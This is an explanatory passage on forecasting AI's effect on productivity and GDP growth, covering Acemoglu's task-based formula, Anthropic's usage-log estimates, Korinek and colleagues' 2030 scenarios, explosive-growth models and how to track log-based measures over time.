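The 11 percent column matches the coverage behind Anthropic's original estimate, and the 31 percent column matches the larger sample with the lower cutoff. The result varies twelvefold with the gain per task (down a column) and sixfold with coverage (across a row), so the gain per task is the more important uncertainty, at least over the range of published estimates. Bottlenecks reduce its importance somewhat. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to reallocate their time, the twelvefold range in the 11 percent column shrinks to ninefold.

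The best evidence on the gain per task would come from timed experiments with current models. The experiments in the table used AI from 2023 or earlier, so the figures in the top two rows are probably too low for today's AI on the tasks that suit it. Usage logs are better evidence on coverage, especially when combined with surveys that ask people doing a task whether they use AI for it. Lower adoption would reduce every figure in the table in proportion.

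Because of task selection, extending coverage to more work would probably lower the average saving. This makes the 5.0 in the bottom right corner the least plausible figure in the table.

Forecasters can also check the product of coverage and speed-up, which surveys measure more directly than either input. American workers reported in mid-2026 that AI saved 2.2 percent of all working hours. Anthropic's 11 percent coverage and fivefold speed-up imply a total log gain of 0.18, about eight times the gain implied by the survey. Anyone who uses the 1.8-point estimate as a forecast should be able to explain where the other seven eighths of the gain will come from, whether wider adoption, better models or savings that workers fail to report.

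### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's critics mostly accept his multiplication but object to what it leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he sets aside the most important ways AI could affect growth. For example, it suggests that productivity growth could double if more fields of research came to rely on computing-intensive AI methods.

Improvements in AI models are the easiest omission to correct because they change the formula's inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* accounts for them by assuming that task times keep falling. New products are harder to include because the formula multiplies each gain by the task's existing share of the economy. A list of office tasks from 1985 would have given no weight to running a website, so no estimate based on speeding up those tasks could have captured the value of the web.

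The estimates also omit faster research, which differs from the other omissions because it can keep growth higher for longer. If AI only speeds up existing work, the extra growth stops once output reaches a higher level. Aghion and Bunel call their 0.68 points a possible lower bound for this reason, but they also point out that a lack of competition among the companies that control data and computing power could hold growth back. AI that improves AI would also raise the formula's inputs, but today's logs don't measure how quickly.

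### How one figure can be both too high and too low

Anthropic said in 2025 that its estimates of time savings probably overstate AI's current effects because they leave out work people do outside the chat. It also said that its growth figure could be an "approximate lower bound" on AI's effect as models improve, although uneven adoption could reduce short-term gains.

These statements are compatible because they concern different dates. Suppose the true speed-up on the 11 percent of working time is 2x instead of 5x. With universal adoption, current AI would then add 0.76 points a year over the decade, and the 1.8-point estimate would be more than double the true gain. If better models later triple workers' speed on 30 percent of working time, the gain would rise to 3.3 points a year, and the 1.8-point estimate would be far too low.

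But the figure is a lower bound only if AI improves enough to outweigh the overstatement. If the speed-up stays at 2x and coverage rises to 20 percent, the result is 1.4 points, still below the supposed bound of 1.8. Coverage would have to reach 26 percent to match it. Calling the figure a lower bound therefore assumes that AI will improve enough, and the 2025 logs contain no evidence that it will.

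### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios in which AI improves over time. Their model treats the economy as many task instances, such as individual contract reviews, that either people or capital can perform. It divides workers into a cognitive group, covering management, professional, sales and office jobs, and everyone else. AI affects only the cognitive group, which makes up 62 percent of employment. Workers who lose cognitive jobs must search for work elsewhere, and the model tracks how long that takes.

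| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All task instances done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Speed-up on those instances | 1.35x | 1.57x | 2.2x |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
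| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2 percent a year and unemployment stays at 3.8 percent. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that current data can't rule out any of them. The modest scenario closely resembles Acemoglu's forecast, with AI used on 4 percent of tasks, compared with his 4.6 percent, and a similar gain on each task. TFP rises by 0.7 percent in both, but the modest scenario reaches that gain by 2030, while Acemoglu's forecast spreads it over ten years.

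Even the extreme scenario uses a speed-up of 2.2x, less than half of what Claude estimated from conversations in 2025. Its 15 percent growth comes mainly from how quickly AI spreads, with the share of task instances done with AI rising from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent at the start of 2030. GDP also depends on how easily the economy can add data centers and other equipment, which usage logs contain no information about. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32 percent above the path without AI, but only 21 percent above it if capital is hard to add, and 43 percent if capital is available without limit at an unchanged return.

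#### What the logs contribute to the scenarios

Some of the model's starting values come from usage logs, including the share of tasks that AI affected in mid-2026, which is 14 percent. Korinek and colleagues also used the logs as a guide to how often AI replaces a worker, since about half of use on Claude.ai and three quarters of use through the API looks like full delegation. They set the share of instances done with AI at 10 percent, based on government surveys of firms. They took the gain per task from field trials and leading companies, and assumed the values for 2030.

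Anthropic's economists therefore use its logs to measure where and how people use AI, but not how much time it saves. Using the logs' fivefold speed-up in the modest scenario instead would raise the TFP gain from 0.7 to about 2.7 percent, close to the substantial scenario's 3.1 percent, without any change in how widely people use AI.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like* reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought its extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought its modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. Workers' reports of time saved support the second criticism. The modest scenario implies a total labor saving of about 1.2 percent by 2030, but workers already reported 2.2 percent in mid-2026. Either workers overstate their savings by a wide margin, much of the saved time produces nothing, or the modest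 scenario is too low.

### Models of explosive growth

Models of explosive growth include a feedback loop that task-based forecasts lack. In an ordinary economy, people can build more machines as output grows, but they can't produce more workers in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu consider what happens if AI removes that limit.

Suppose an economy doubles its machines and its AI workers that can do everything people do. Output doubles, and so does the amount of research. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that doubling research eventually improves technology by about 27 percent. Output has then more than doubled, so the economy can double its machines and AI workers again sooner, and growth keeps speeding up. If AI can do only some of the work, human workers remain scarce and this feedback weakens.

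Korinek and colleagues' model can't produce this kind of explosion. In their extreme scenario, extra research improves technology by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical tasks slow research and discoveries take decades to have their full effect. The model has no link from research to better AI, so any gains from AI improving itself have to be built into the assumed speed-ups. Korinek and colleagues say their research effect is probably a lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought they might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

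Skeptics of explosive growth expect the slowest steps in research to limit the loop. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes Jones's version of this argument, in which steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks in producing ideas. Aghion and Bunel give the example of AI that suggests millions of possible new materials, which scientists still have to test in experiments. Claude's logs are consistent with this view so far, since scientists hardly use Claude for physical work. But the disagreement is mainly about whether future AI and robots will remove such bottlenecks, which current usage can't settle.

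### Logs as an early indicator

Logs are more useful for measuring how AI use is changing than for predicting a growth rate. Companies can update them every week, long before a change would show up clearly in national statistics. Task coverage is the most informative measure because the scenarios differ so much in how quickly it rises. The growth curves in Korinek and colleagues' model imply these shares of all task instances done with AI:

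| Start of year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The paths are too close to distinguish reliably in 2027, but by 2028 the extreme path is more than three times the modest one. Logs alone can't measure this share, so researchers would need to combine them with surveys of how often people use AI for each task. The survey estimate that workers use AI in 6.3 percent of their hours isn't directly comparable with the table, because it may include hours in which AI helped only briefly.

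In Korinek and colleagues' model, the share of work that people delegate completely to AI has a large effect on wages, unemployment and the demand for capital. It has almost no direct effect on TFP, because a given cost saving counts the same whether AI assists a worker or replaces one. A rise in delegation on the same set of tasks would therefore be an early warning of disruption in the labor market, even if productivity growth had not changed.

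The length of the tasks people bring to AI can show whether they are trusting it with larger jobs. If the average task goes from one that would take an hour without AI to one that would take eight, people are probably using AI for work it could not do before. But this measure depends most on the AI judge, and Anthropic's average more than doubled between two reports that used slightly different prompts.

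To follow these measures over several years, a forecaster would need to record how the researchers produced them as well as the results:

| Measure | What to keep the same | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task coverage | Sample size and the minimum use per worker | Surveys of people who do each task |
| Full delegation | Mix of tasks and products | Time people spend checking and correcting |
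| Length of tasks | The judge, its prompt and what counts as one task | Timed work without AI |
| Time saving | All of the above | Randomized experiments on similar tasks |

Companies will replace their judge models, but they can link the old and new results by having both judges score the same fixed set of transcripts. Suppose the old judge estimates an average of 90 minutes for the fixed set and the new one estimates 70. If the new judge then estimates an average of 84 minutes for next year's conversations, that corresponds to 108 minutes on the old judge's scale, so the tasks have become 20 percent longer. Without the adjustment, the average would appear to have fallen from 90 minutes to 84. The adjustment works best if the two judges differ by about the same proportion on short and long tasks, which companies can also check with the fixed set.

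Forecasters can also test whether the logs predict productivity growth. They could record each industry's task coverage now, along with a forecast of its productivity growth, and check the results two or three years later. If productivity in industries with fast-rising coverage did not grow faster than its earlier trend, coverage would deserve little weight in the next forecast. The test would need dozens of industries, because any one of them could easily do well or badly for other reasons.
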